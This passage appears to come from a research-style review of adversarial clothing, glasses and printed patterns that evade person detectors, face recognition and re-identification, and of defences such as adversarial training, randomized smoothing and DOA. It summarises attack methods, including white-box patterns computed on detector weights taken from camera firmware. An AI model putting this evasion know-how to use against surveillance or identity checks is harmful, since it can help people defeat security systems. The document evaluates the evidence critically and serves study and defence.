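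The team used these matched corners to fit a thin plate spline, a formula for bending a flat picture smoothly. For a point at horizontal position $\phi$ and vertical position $\psi$, the formula gives the distance it moves in one direction:

$$\Delta = a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(r_i),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole picture. The sum adds the bending. In it, $r_i$ is the distance from the point to corner $i$, and $c_i$ sets how much that corner contributes. One formula gives the horizontal movement and another the vertical. The program applied these measured distortions to the pattern along with the usual random changes, so that the pattern would still work when folded as in the videos. To account for printing, the team fitted a quadratic formula to 960 printed colours instead of using the non-printability score, because they found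 its weight hard to set.

They then filmed people in the finished T-shirts, usually walking beside others in ordinary clothes. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, simulated | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, simulated | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method without the cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
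| New method with the cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The last two rows are good evidence that the cloth model helped. The 57% figure is an average of 64% indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% with new people and places. The T-shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees from head-on, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees. The rate also fell to 32% when the wearer was sitting, because the pose hid part of the pattern. In simulation, a pattern made for one of the two detectors fooled the other only 10% to 13% of the time.

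Wu's team got the opposite result from a similar cloth model. Adding thin plate splines made their patterns less effective on both posters and clothes. They blamed the difficulty of the calculation, since the same pattern also did poorly in simulation. The results may differ because Xu's team fitted their distortions to a real T-shirt in motion, whereas Wu's team simulated random crumpling.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* reports a success rate of only about 50% for its best sweatshirts against YOLOv2, and the sweatshirts did not transfer well to other detectors. The team photographed one person in each design at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. In a separate test with posters, the YOLOv2 pattern performed poorly when held upside down, so the detector was responding to the specific pattern and not just to a bright rectangle over the chest.

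Researchers used "paper dolls" to find out why patterns work less well when printed than in digital images. They printed photographs of people, laid small paper patches on them, and photographed the result. The patches were sharp, flat and perfectly placed, yet did only slightly better than full-sized posters. The researchers concluded that the camera's limited resolution, image processing and compression caused most of the loss.

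### Covering the whole body

A camera cannot see a patch on the chest when the wearer turns around. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore designed a repeating pattern that could cover a whole garment and be partly visible from any side, described in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. They made it into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) had already modelled the curve of the body, wrinkles, angles and partly hidden patterns. Its clothes evaded YOLOv2 in up to 100% of tests when the wearer stood still and 77% when the wearer moved.

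Later attacks simulate the wearer in three dimensions. In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) trained a neural network on video of a person to draw that person in new poses. They then computed a pattern that worked on average across random poses, camera positions, lighting and backgrounds. In simulation, the pattern's success depended heavily on how much of the body it covered.

| Area covered | R-CNN detector | YOLOv3 |
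|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 23% | 41% |
| Upper body and arms | 47% | 65% |
| Upper body and thighs | 56% | 67% |
| Upper body, arms and thighs | 84% | 88% |

Li's team printed the pattern on long-sleeved tops and trousers. The clothes hid the wearer from the detector used to compute the pattern in 82% of frames in one test and 92% to 98% in another. They also hid the wearer from two detectors not used to compute it, Mask R-CNN in 78% of frames and Deformable DETR in 65%. The paper's widely quoted 49.5% success rate against YOLOv8, which was also not used to compute the pattern, comes from a simulation in which the figure did not change its pose.

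Independent figures for *UV-Attack* are lower. *VFACamou* (2026), which proposes a rival camouflage, reports success rates for it of 43% to 52% against Faster R-CNN and 5% to 58% against the newer YOLOv9, across three sets of tests. Researchers who compare their method with a competitor's have a reason to tune theirs more carefully, so the true rates may lie between the two papers' figures.

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one outfit could also fool detectors with added defences. Two people wearing a printed shirt and trousers turned in a circle in front of a camera, and Faster R-CNN missed them in 96% of frames. The same outfit fooled nine defended versions of the detector in at least 65% of frames. It worked least well when the wearer stood sideways, because less of the pattern was visible.

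One of the nine defences was adversarial training. Clothes designed without using the defended detector fooled it in only 5% of frames, but the rate rose to 65% when the team used that detector to compute the pattern. However, the detector had been trained only on faint changes to the image, of at most 4 steps on a colour scale of 255, so the result is little evidence of how well a detector trained on patterned clothes would resist. The percentages are also consistent with a test of just 128 frames, and Faster R-CNN dates from 2015.

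In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested camouflage patterns against current detectors, including YOLOv13 and YOLO26. Their program builds a pattern from small tiles, adjusting the shapes within each tile and choosing where each tile goes. In simulations that placed a computer model of a person in front of street photographs, the pattern hid the person in 86.2% of cases on average across the detectors. The team also made and wore the clothes, but the 86.2% covers only the simulations.

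Clothes can also hide people from detectors that use thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers stood in the same positions in three kinds of clothing. YOLOv9 missed them in 80% of indoor images when they wore the computed design, 27% when they wore a random pattern and 7% when they wore ordinary clothes. The outdoor figures were 77%, 23% and 8%. Few experiments with visible patterns include such clear comparisons. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), researchers filmed 116 videos with paired visible and thermal cameras and found that one outfit could evade several detectors that combine both kinds of image.

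### When the detector misses the body but not the face

Recent person detectors are still vulnerable, but a system can fail to detect a person's body and still find their face. The recognition systems described earlier begin with a face detector, which doesn't depend on a person detector. Wu and colleagues point out that their clothes leave the face uncovered. If the camera has a clear view of the face and the system searches the whole image for faces, recognition can proceed as usual. The clothes protect the wearer's identity only if the system limits its search for faces to the boxes supplied by a person detector.

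Even then, some attacks reported as successful wouldn't protect Alice. Many studies count a person as hidden unless the detector draws a box that sufficiently matches the one around the whole body. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and usually require at least 0.5. Suppose Alice fills a box 100 pixels wide and 400 high, and the detector marks only her head and chest, in a box 100 wide and 150 high. The match is 15,000/40,000, or 0.375, so the attack counts as a success even though the detector has found a person and the box includes her face.

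Li and colleagues tested the repeating pattern of Hu and colleagues on simulated people in varied poses. Its success rate was 18% under the usual rule for counting detections, but only 1.5% when almost any overlapping "person" box counted. The success rate of Li and colleagues' own pattern fell from 93% to 86%.

### Confusing software that matches people by dress

Person re-identification software tracks a person across surveillance cameras without using the face. An operator picks an image of someone, and a neural network ranks images from other cameras by their similarity to it. The network compares whole bodies, so clothing strongly affects the ranking.

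A conspicuous pattern would normally help such a system, because it appears on the same person in every picture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, looked for a pattern that the network would interpret differently from different camera positions. If $s$ is the network's similarity score, they minimized the average of

$$s(x^o,x^-)-\beta\,s(x^o,x^+)$$

All three images show the wearer with the pattern on. The images $x^o$ and $x^+$ come from one camera, $x^-$ comes from another, and $\beta$ is a weight. Minimizing this expression pushes apart images from different cameras and pulls together images from the same one, so the network groups the wearer's pictures by camera instead of by person. For impersonation, the team added a term that raised the wearer's similarity to a chosen person.

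The attacker needs the network's weights and pictures of herself from the right viewpoints. The team suggested that she could take these pictures by secretly placing her own cameras beside the surveillance cameras. The team limited the pattern to the shape of a logo or graffiti so that it would look like decoration, and varied the brightness and blur while calculating it.

Five people wore printed patterns at 14 positions, mostly 5 to 10 metres from a camera. The search collection held images of the wearer from other cameras and of nearly 800 other people. According to the paper, the pattern reduced the share of searches that ranked the wearer first from 87.9% to 27.1%. But the 87.9% is the network's accuracy on a collection of 30 people. The position-by-position results imply that the five wearers came first in every search without the pattern and in about 26% with it. In a test of impersonation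 on a different network, the chosen person came first in 47% of searches.

The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The team ran 100 searches per position, but every result is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each of the five wearers either always succeeded or always failed there. At one of the farther positions, the system still found four of the five. The wearer's average similarity to her other pictures fell only from about 0.84 to 0.69, which was enough for strangers to rank above her but might not be in a smaller collection. The team left attacks that don't require access to the network for later work.

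The pattern does not affect face recognition. If one of the cameras gets a usable picture of the wearer's face, the system can crop it and identify her, even if it matches her clothes badly. Changing into a different jacket between cameras might also have the same effect as the pattern. The team objected that a change of appearance would attract the attention of human guards, but this objection is more plausible in a monitored corridor than across a city.

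### Printing a second face on a T-shirt

A shirt printed with an ordinary portrait requires no adversarial calculation. The wearer hopes that the system will recognise the portrait instead of her. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) studied this as a way to impersonate someone at an automated border gate in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*. The wearer could hide the shirt under a jacket until she reached the camera, and could put a hand behind the printed face to give it some depth.

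The team used 1,608 images of eight people wearing 100 T-shirts, each printed with an artificially generated face. They ran three face detectors on the images and recorded how often each found the real face and the printed one. The table gives the averages for four of the eight poses.

| Pose | Real face found | Printed face found |
|---|---|---|
| Standing normally | 100% | 100% |
| Wearing a face mask | 97.4% | 99.8% |
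| Looking down | 96.2% | 100% |
| Covering the face with the hands | 7.6% | 99.2% |

Wearing such a shirt to avoid recognition achieves very little, because the detectors found the wearer's real face in every image when she stood normally. A system that compares every face it finds would recognise her as usual and might also report the person on her shirt. A system that keeps only one face might pick either, since RetinaFace, for example, gave both faces an average confidence of 0.98 in the normal pose. The results are some evidence that a shirt doesn't easily stop a face detector from finding the real face, though nobody designed these shirts to do that.

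Impersonation is a more serious threat if the wearer hides her own face. Ibsen and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same T-shirts in which two face recognition systems accepted about 99% of attacks. The high figure is unsurprising because that study assumed the attacker had printed the same picture the system would compare her with, such as the photograph in a stolen identity document.

Checks that examine only the cropped face perform poorly against these shirts. The best of five such methods missed about 12.5% of attacks when adjusted to reject the same share of genuine users. Ibsen's team used a simpler check, which tests whether the face is where a face should be. Their program runs a person detector and a face detector on the full image and measures how far the top of the lowest face is below the top of the body. If the body starts at pixel row 60, a real face might start at row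 80 and a printed one at row 400.

This check separated all 1,608 attack images from 152 genuine ones. However, the team chose the best threshold using the same images, and every picture showed one person in front of a plain white wall. The method would need changes for a crowd, where a short person's real face could appear far below a tall person's head. An attacker could also pull the shirt up in front of her face, and for that case the team recommends adding the usual checks on the cropped face.

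The check also depends on the person detector, which a computed pattern around the printed face might fool. If the program finds no person, it returns no score. At a border gate, the operator could refuse entry whenever the camera detects a face without a body.

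## Do the anti-recognition clothes and glasses on sale work?

Some of the clothes on sale in 2026 can hide the wearer from some person detectors, and some of the glasses can stop a phone from recognising its owner. It is much less certain whether any of them can hide a person's identity from a surveillance camera. None of the products below appears to have a public test of this that states the camera, distance, lighting and number of trials.

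The products use two methods. Garments carry printed or knitted patterns meant to confuse software that analyses ordinary images, while eyewear reflects or blocks infrared light, which people can't see but some cameras use. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* calls both "adversarial clothing", although the eyewear has no computed pattern. Yaacov (2026), in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*, also includes infrared lights and signal-blocking accessories. Blocking a phone's signal may prevent someone from tracking the phone, but it doesn't affect cameras.

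### What the sellers claim

Adversarial Apparel's sales page, *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts*, advertises patterns that disrupt "facial recognition, body mapping, and AI object detection". The facial recognition claim is the least plausible, because face recognition systems crop the image to the face, which leaves out the shirt. I found no tests of these shirts for any of the three claims.

The Italian label Cap_able sells knitwear with adversarial patterns. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reported the label's claim that its clothes make wearers invisible to facial recognition. In the same article, NtechLab, which makes face recognition software, replied that its technology works anyway. Both companies could have accurate test results. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, Cap_able tests its products on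 YOLO, which detects objects and people. A garment can defeat YOLO while NtechLab's software still matches the wearer's uncovered face. There appear to be no published trial counts for either claim.

The designer Simon Weckert's "Digital Camouflage" shirt got similar publicity in August 2026. Ravenscroft (2026) wrote in *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt, a claim too broad to establish by testing a few systems. Koebler (2026) watched the shirt in action and made a milder claim in his title, *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. A demonstration can show that the shirt works on one set-up, but measuring its success rate requires repeated trials, and none seem to be public.

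### A walk past a home camera

Mozilla's reviewer, a writer in Paris, tried several brands. She set up an Imou security camera, a home model popular in Europe, to alert her phone whenever it detected a person. She then walked in front of it, first without any of the products and then wearing each one.

| Product | Person alert from home camera | Pose-recognition software | Face login |
|---|---|---|---|
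| Yelo Pomelo, four products | No alert | Still worked | Not reported |
| AntiAI Clothing, all garments tried | No alert | Still worked | Not reported |
| Reflectacles glasses | Alert | Not reported | Failed on an iPhone and a Windows computer |

She also lists Cap_able, Oogaly and RiotAssembly among the brands tested, but gives no separate results for them.

This is evidence that the garments can affect a commercial product that their makers presumably had no special access to. The camera did send an alert for the glasses, which makes it less likely that it had simply stopped sending alerts. But the review doesn't give the distance, the lighting or the number of walks. If each garment was tested on a single walk, four garments that each hide their wearer only half the time would all pass about one time in 16.

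There was also no comparison with an ordinary garment in an equally busy print. That matters because a random pattern alone can hide some people, as it did in the thermal camera tests.

For the pose test, the reviewer trained a model with Google's Teachable Machine, a web tool for building simple image classifiers. Pose software typically locates body parts, such as shoulders and elbows, instead of just drawing a box around a person. Her model kept working when she wore the garments that had defeated the Imou camera. The reviewer reports no test of the garments against face recognition.

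Prices range from $8 for an AntiAI medical mask to $770 for Cap_able's most expensive garment. Yelo Pomelo told the reviewer that it had made 3,400 sales on Etsy in six years, though some were for products with no anti-recognition purpose.

### Glasses that reflect or block infrared

Many security cameras light a dark scene with infrared lamps and record what bounces back. Face login on iPhones and Windows computers also uses infrared cameras, day and night. Reflective glasses frames send much of the infrared light back towards the camera, and the glare can cover part of the face. Lenses that block infrared can look nearly clear to other people but dark to the camera, so they hide the eyes from the camera.

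These glasses remove information from the image, so the wearer doesn't need gradients, access to the network or photographs of herself. The same pair should affect any system that depends on an infrared image of the face, but it should do little against a camera that records visible light, as most surveillance cameras do in daytime.

Mozilla Foundation's results for Reflectacles fit this account. The reviewer's iPhone couldn't recognise her when she wore the glasses, and a colleague's Windows login couldn't recognise him either. The Imou camera still detected a person, which isn't surprising since the glasses leave the whole body in view.

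However, a failed phone login is fairly weak evidence that a product works. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) mentions a researcher who couldn't unlock their phone while wearing dusty safety goggles. A phone that rejects its owner just asks for a passcode, so its maker can set a strict threshold for a match. A shop's camera may use visible light and a more lenient threshold.

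Petrelli's team also built glasses that shine light at the camera, as Yamada and colleagues had done with near-infrared. They wore the glasses themselves and tested them against the VGG and FaceNet recognition networks in DeepFace, an open-source package. The ultraviolet version worked in different light conditions, but the infrared version failed in daylight with one of the cameras. This supports the same caution about using infrared by day, although the test didn't include Reflectacles, which emit no light.

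The team's design work suggests why an effective disguise is hard to turn into a product. Six product designers came up with 120 ideas, the researchers chose 50 to pursue, and 19 got past the software in the laboratory. All the successful ones hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, while masks that left those areas visible failed. The ultraviolet glasses needed eight lights, a bulky frame and trailing wires, so for tests with volunteers the team replaced them with an off-the-shelf frame and four points of visible light. They concluded that putting comfort and ease of use first had "drastically compromised the effectiveness of the disguises". A company selling eyewear for daily use has even more reason to put comfort and ease of use first.

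### What noRecognition measured

The most ambitious of the new clothing projects is noRecognition, by Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City. He presented it in early August 2026 at Black Hat and Def Con, two security conferences in Las Vegas. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) describes a limited line of neck gaiters, T-shirts, sweatshirts, stickers and patches, each with a pattern generated for one person. Swearingen sought $5,000 on Kickstarter. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that he had raised $194,103 from 1,138 backers by 4 September. That is an average of about $171 per backer.

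Publicity for the project emphasises its 31.7 million digital tests. That number measures how long the software searched for patterns, not how often a finished garment works. The search did rule out some ideas. rawveg reports that Swearingen tried shirts covered in text and others covered in dozens of human faces before settling on dense geometric noise.

hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur-radio blog post that uses another name for the project, lists the eleven models and gives two success rates. Both come from simulation.

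| Task | Model | Wearer undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | YOLOv5, extracted from commercial cameras | 61.7% (148 of 240) |
| Person detection | YOLOv5s | 90% |
| Person detection | YOLOv8n and two SSD detectors | No figure found |
| Face detection | InsightFace, RetinaFace and two versions of MTCNN | No figure found |
| Face recognition | ArcFace and FaceNet | No figure found |

The first row is the most interesting because its network came from the firmware of working cameras. Swearingen examined a YOLOv5 file that rawveg identifies as coming from Flock Safety, whose number-plate cameras operate in thousands of American communities. Having the exact weights makes this a white-box attack, but only until the company changes the model.

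The project rightly tests patterns on people whose images weren't used to compute them, and compares each pattern with a plain black garment covering the same area. The difference between the two rates is the pattern's own contribution. But 61.7% appears to be the raw rate, and the blog doesn't give the rate for black garments. The pattern would account for about 52 percentage points if the detector missed 10% of people in black, but only about 22 if it missed 40%.

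The simulated garments also covered the whole body, unlike a T-shirt, and Li and colleagues' pattern worked far less often when it covered only the upper body.

Price's preview of Swearingen's Black Hat talk, "Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?", described an attack on person detection, face detection and identity matching together. The preview, *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, said the patterns were tested against the same model architectures that run inside Clearview AI, Axon body cameras and Palantir systems. Two networks can share an architecture and have different weights, so this is not equivalent to testing those companies' products. Price also said that the talk would end with a live demonstration of ten models failing. No public account of the outcome seems to give distances or trial counts.

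The notes to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, a 31 August interview with Swearingen, describe person detection and facial recognition as "different problems". The two published rates are for person detection only. The blog rates the patterns "high" against ArcFace and FaceNet but gives no number. The neck gaiter has the best chance of the garments on sale of affecting recognition, since the wearer can pull it up over her face. Petrelli's team got past their software with patterned snoods, which are much like gaiters, and designers had made those patterns without computation. A test of the gaiter would therefore need the black-cloth comparison more than any other.

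Fast Company Middle East says the brand promises patterns good enough to scramble 11 models, but quotes Swearingen as still "finding that one pattern that works across many models at once". He says he has beaten every model he has tested, one at a time. A buyer walking through a city doesn't know which model is behind each camera, so she needs one pattern that works against many of them. He also keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to check his results.

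The first public test used a car. TechSpot reports that Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, also treats the demonstration as a success. This is useful evidence that a printed pattern can work on a real camera, but a sweatshirt folds and swings as its wearer moves, unlike a car's panels. The test also didn't involve face recognition. TechSpot notes that the pattern doesn't stop the camera from recording, so someone could still watch the footage or run it through different software. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, calls the results promising but sees "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

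### Clothing as protest

Hill (2026) asked in *‘Adversarial clothing’*, a Guardian report from 17 July, whether such garments were about to become mainstream. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, thought one celebrity wearing one to a high-profile event would be enough to make that happen. Hill wrote that the patterns are "said to exploit weaknesses in some computer vision systems", and that experts say their effectiveness depends on the system and the conditions. I found no tests of Vollebak's garments.

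Schneier (2026) was harsher in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, calling the clothes "mostly security theater". He argued that nobody should trust them without serious testing, and that even a tested garment might fail against the next version of the software. The research on transfer supports his point about new versions, because an updated detector is in effect a different network.

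Besides protection, Tidball's case for the clothes was that they were fashionable, made a public statement, and could spread awareness and encourage debate. Designers have said similar things for years. In 2017 Adam Harvey, whose make-up designs had targeted the Viola–Jones detector, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can this clothing defeat face recognition software?* that his lighthearted-looking ideas had drawn attention to important topics. Cap_able talks of "opening the discussion" about the misuse of biometric cameras. Schneier quotes a commentator named Bell, who says that "none of these products are tried and tested" but values them as "a visible sign of resistance".

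The clothes can work as protest even if every pattern fails. A protest garment has to be noticed by people, so a loud print helps, whereas Sharif and colleagues wanted their glasses to pass unnoticed. Vargas (2026) concludes in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak* that the clothes currently work better as a privacy statement than as reliable protection. Critics cited by Mozilla Foundation also think the clothes do more to raise awareness than to change anything, partly because a shirt can't stop companies from collecting data online.

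Selling clothing as a statement becomes risky when the seller promotes it by claiming that it works against face recognition. Schneier worries that people will "mistakenly rely on this stuff". A demonstrator who trusts her sweatshirt may leave her face uncovered at a march where she would otherwise have worn a mask, and the cameras could then identify her. Sellers could avoid that risk by dropping the claim, and wearing the sweatshirt would still make the same statement.

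The statement's effect is harder to judge. The clothes got a lot of press in the summer of 2026, and more than a thousand people backed noRecognition. Hill reports that Britain's biometrics watchdogs had recently called for more laws and a regulator, but there is no sign that clothing prompted them.

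## Can a recognition system be trained to resist adversarial glasses?

Bill Swearingen withholds his strongest patterns from camera operators, but they can train their systems without them. In adversarial training, an operator computes attacks on her own network and trains it to classify the attacked images correctly. This has made face recognition networks much harder to fool with glasses in some experiments, but has barely helped in others.

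### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the average error low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low after an attacker has done her worst to every photograph:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training photograph, $y$ is the person in it, $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes she may choose from. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training photographs. The maximum inside the brackets is a dodging attack, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. The program alternates between attacking a batch of photographs using the current weights and adjusting the weights so that the system identifies the people in the altered photographs correctly.

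In a made-up example, one set of weights has an average error of 0.1 on ordinary photographs and 3.0 on attacked ones, while another has 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select the first set because it considers only the error on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training would select the second because its error on attacked photographs is lower, even though its error on ordinary ones is higher. This is why adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy, the share of ordinary photographs that the system classifies correctly.

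It also takes time. If the attack uses ten gradient steps, each photograph needs about eleven rounds of calculation instead of one. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, give this extra computation as a reason why adversarial training is slower than training on clean images. The program can't save time by computing the attacks once and reusing them, because the network might learn to cope with those particular patterns and stay weak against new ones. (The harmless glasses that Sharif and colleagues added to their training photographs in 2019 weren't attacks at all.)

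The set $\Delta$ of changes allowed in training matters most, because a network learns to resist those changes and is not guaranteed to resist others.

### Faint noise and strong colours

Most adversarial training uses images with faint changes across the whole picture. In 2020 Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested whether it also protects against adversarial glasses. Their network recognised ten people, and they tested it on 470 photographs with the glasses digitally added. The attacker had full access to the network, including its weights after adversarial training.

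The protection was poor. The network's accuracy on attacked images (robust accuracy) stayed under 40%, and its accuracy on unattacked images (clean accuracy) fell below 70%. Random guessing among ten people would be right 10% of the time.

The size of the changes explains much of this. Suppose the training lets each colour value move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the changes can total about 1.2 million steps. The glasses of 2016 covered roughly 3,300 pixels, or 9,900 colour values. If each of those moves by 128 steps, the total is about 1.3 million. The totals are similar, but each colour value on the glasses moves 16 times further than the training allowed. Zhang and colleagues' clothes defeated an adversarially trained person detector that had the same weakness.

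Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik also tested randomized smoothing, which did even worse, with robust accuracy below 20%. A smoothed system makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, and takes the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\eta$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. The attraction of the method is that it comes with a proof. If the winning name gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, then no change with a length below

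$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

With colours on a scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 0.64. If the vote is 99.9% to 0.1%, it covers changes up to about 1.5. Glasses that move 9,900 values by 0.5 each make a change of length about 50, so the guarantee, though still correct, doesn't cover them.

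### Training on rectangles

The three researchers' proposed remedy was to change $\Delta$. Their method, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), lets the imagined attacker paint a small rectangle anywhere on the photograph in any colours. They didn't train on glasses, because an operator can't know in advance whether an attacker will wear glasses, a sticker or something else.

For a rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels, which covers about 10% of the image, the training works like this:

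1. Calculate the gradient for a training photograph.
2. Add up the strength of the gradient inside every possible position of the rectangle, and keep the 30 positions with the highest totals.
3. Cover each of those 30 areas in turn with a plain rectangle, run the network, and choose the position that causes the largest error.
4. Fill the rectangle at that position with an adversarial pattern, using repeated gradient steps.
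5. Adjust the network's weights so that it recognises the person despite the pattern, and go on to the next photograph.

The shortcut in the second step makes the method practical. A rectangle 100 pixels wide and 50 pixels high can start at 125 different columns and 175 different rows of a 224 × 224 pixel image. An exhaustive search that moves the rectangle one pixel at a time would therefore have to run the network on 125 × 175 = 21,875 covered versions of every photograph, each time the training passes through the collection. The shortcut reduces this to 30 runs per photograph, plus one gradient calculation. Moving the rectangle five pixels at a time without the shortcut would still take 875 runs per photograph.

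The shortcut can miss the worst position because the gradient measures the effect of a slight change to each pixel, while the rectangle replaces the pixels completely. Covering each of the 30 candidates and checking the error corrects for some of this, but the search still misses the worst position if it isn't among those 30.

*A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (Xie, Luo and Lu, 2023) puts DOA's accuracy against glasses on the ten-person network at about 85%, which would be roughly 400 of the 470 photographs. Tong and colleagues describe the improvement as 80%. If they mean percentage points, the two figures suggest that the unprotected network had failed almost completely. The attacker computed the glasses on the protected network itself, so the result doesn't depend on keeping the defence secret.

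Xie and colleagues consider 85% far too low for real use, but that depends on the use. Someone trying to stay anonymous in a crowd may be filmed for several seconds and would have to fool the network in every video frame, so a network that is right in 85% of them could be a serious obstacle. However, the video frames would resemble one another, and a pattern that works in one is likely to work in the next.

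### The same training on other networks

FACESEC, co-written by Tong and Vorobeychik, two of the three people behind DOA, put the method through a harder test. The team used DOA to retrain five closed-set systems, each built to recognise 100 people, and attacked them with simulated glasses, stickers and face masks. The stickers covered the cheeks and forehead. The masks carried a coarse grid of 16 by 8 coloured blocks, because cloth can't show fine detail.

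Tong and colleagues found that protection against one object often didn't extend to another. The retrained VGGFace system correctly classified more than 70% of images with glasses or stickers but was very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, DOA cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but did considerably less against glasses and stickers. On the other four systems, masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

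Size may be part of the reason. Before the program fits the coloured grid to a face, the grid fills about a quarter of the image, two and a half times the area of the training rectangle. But size can't be the whole explanation, because VGGFace resisted the stickers, which covered about 20%. Tong's team had placed the stickers on parts of the face that matter less for recognition. Size doesn't explain FaceNet's resistance to masks either.

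DOA did much worse in a later test. In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied it to MobileFaceNet, a small network they had trained to recognise 100 people. The protected network's accuracy was 3% against pasted glasses. Even against randomly placed rectangles, the kind of attack DOA trains for, its accuracy was only 31%, compared with 14% for an undefended network.

The FACESEC systems also had to tell 100 people apart, so the number of people doesn't explain the gap. MobileFaceNet may be too small to learn both tasks. Liu's team was also testing DOA as a rival to its own method, so it had less reason to tune it carefully. The 85% from 2020 comes from a test of one network on ten people, and an operator couldn't assume she would get the same result on her own network.

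### What a secret design is worth

To compute glasses against a protected network, an attacker needs that network or a good imitation of it. FACESEC measured how much different kinds of knowledge about the target system help the attacker. The table gives the success rate of simulated dodging glasses against the five closed-set systems before any protective training. An attacker who didn't know a system's architecture (its arrangement of layers) used a combination of the other four systems as a substitute.

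| System | Knows neither | Knows the training photographs | Knows the architecture | Has full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

Knowing the architecture multiplied an attacker's success rate by three to nine, while knowing the training photographs hardly helped. Impersonation remained difficult in both cases. An attacker who knew only the architecture succeeded at it in at most 5% of attempts, except on FaceNet, where the figure was 28%.

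The comparison has two weaknesses. The attacker without the training photographs still had other photographs of the same 100 people, so she was missing less than the label implies. Also, Tong and colleagues built each closed-set system by adding a final layer to a published network and training it further. If they built the attacker's substitutes the same way, an attacker who knew the architecture also had a substitute with the same starting weights as the target system.

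A separate test on open-set systems avoids that second problem. The test used faint whole-image noise computed on a new FaceNet, which was trained on different photographs from the original. The noise fooled the original FaceNet 94% of the time. Between ArcFace networks with different architectures but the same training photographs, noise transferred only around 50% of the time. This supports the finding about architecture, though for noise rather than glasses. Glasses and stickers mostly transferred only about 20% of the time in the open-set tests.

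An operator therefore gains some protection from keeping a system's design secret, but very little from keeping its training data secret. But many systems use published designs such as ArcFace, and Swearingen's work on a detector taken from working cameras shows that a design can also be recovered from the product.

### Open-set systems

Face recognition systems for phones, border gates and police searches have to handle people who were not in their training data. FACESEC found such open-set systems easier to fool, even when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training photographs. The table compares the attacker's success at dodging.

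| Attack | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |
| Faint noise on the whole image | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |

Every wearable attack worked better against the open-set versions, and only the faint noise worked worse. The gap was also wide when several people shared a pattern. With full access to the 101-layer ArcFace network, a pair of glasses computed for twenty people fooled the closed-set version 2% of the time and the open-set version 65%. The glasses were tested on the same twenty people whose photographs were used to compute them, which is an easier task than making glasses that work for strangers.

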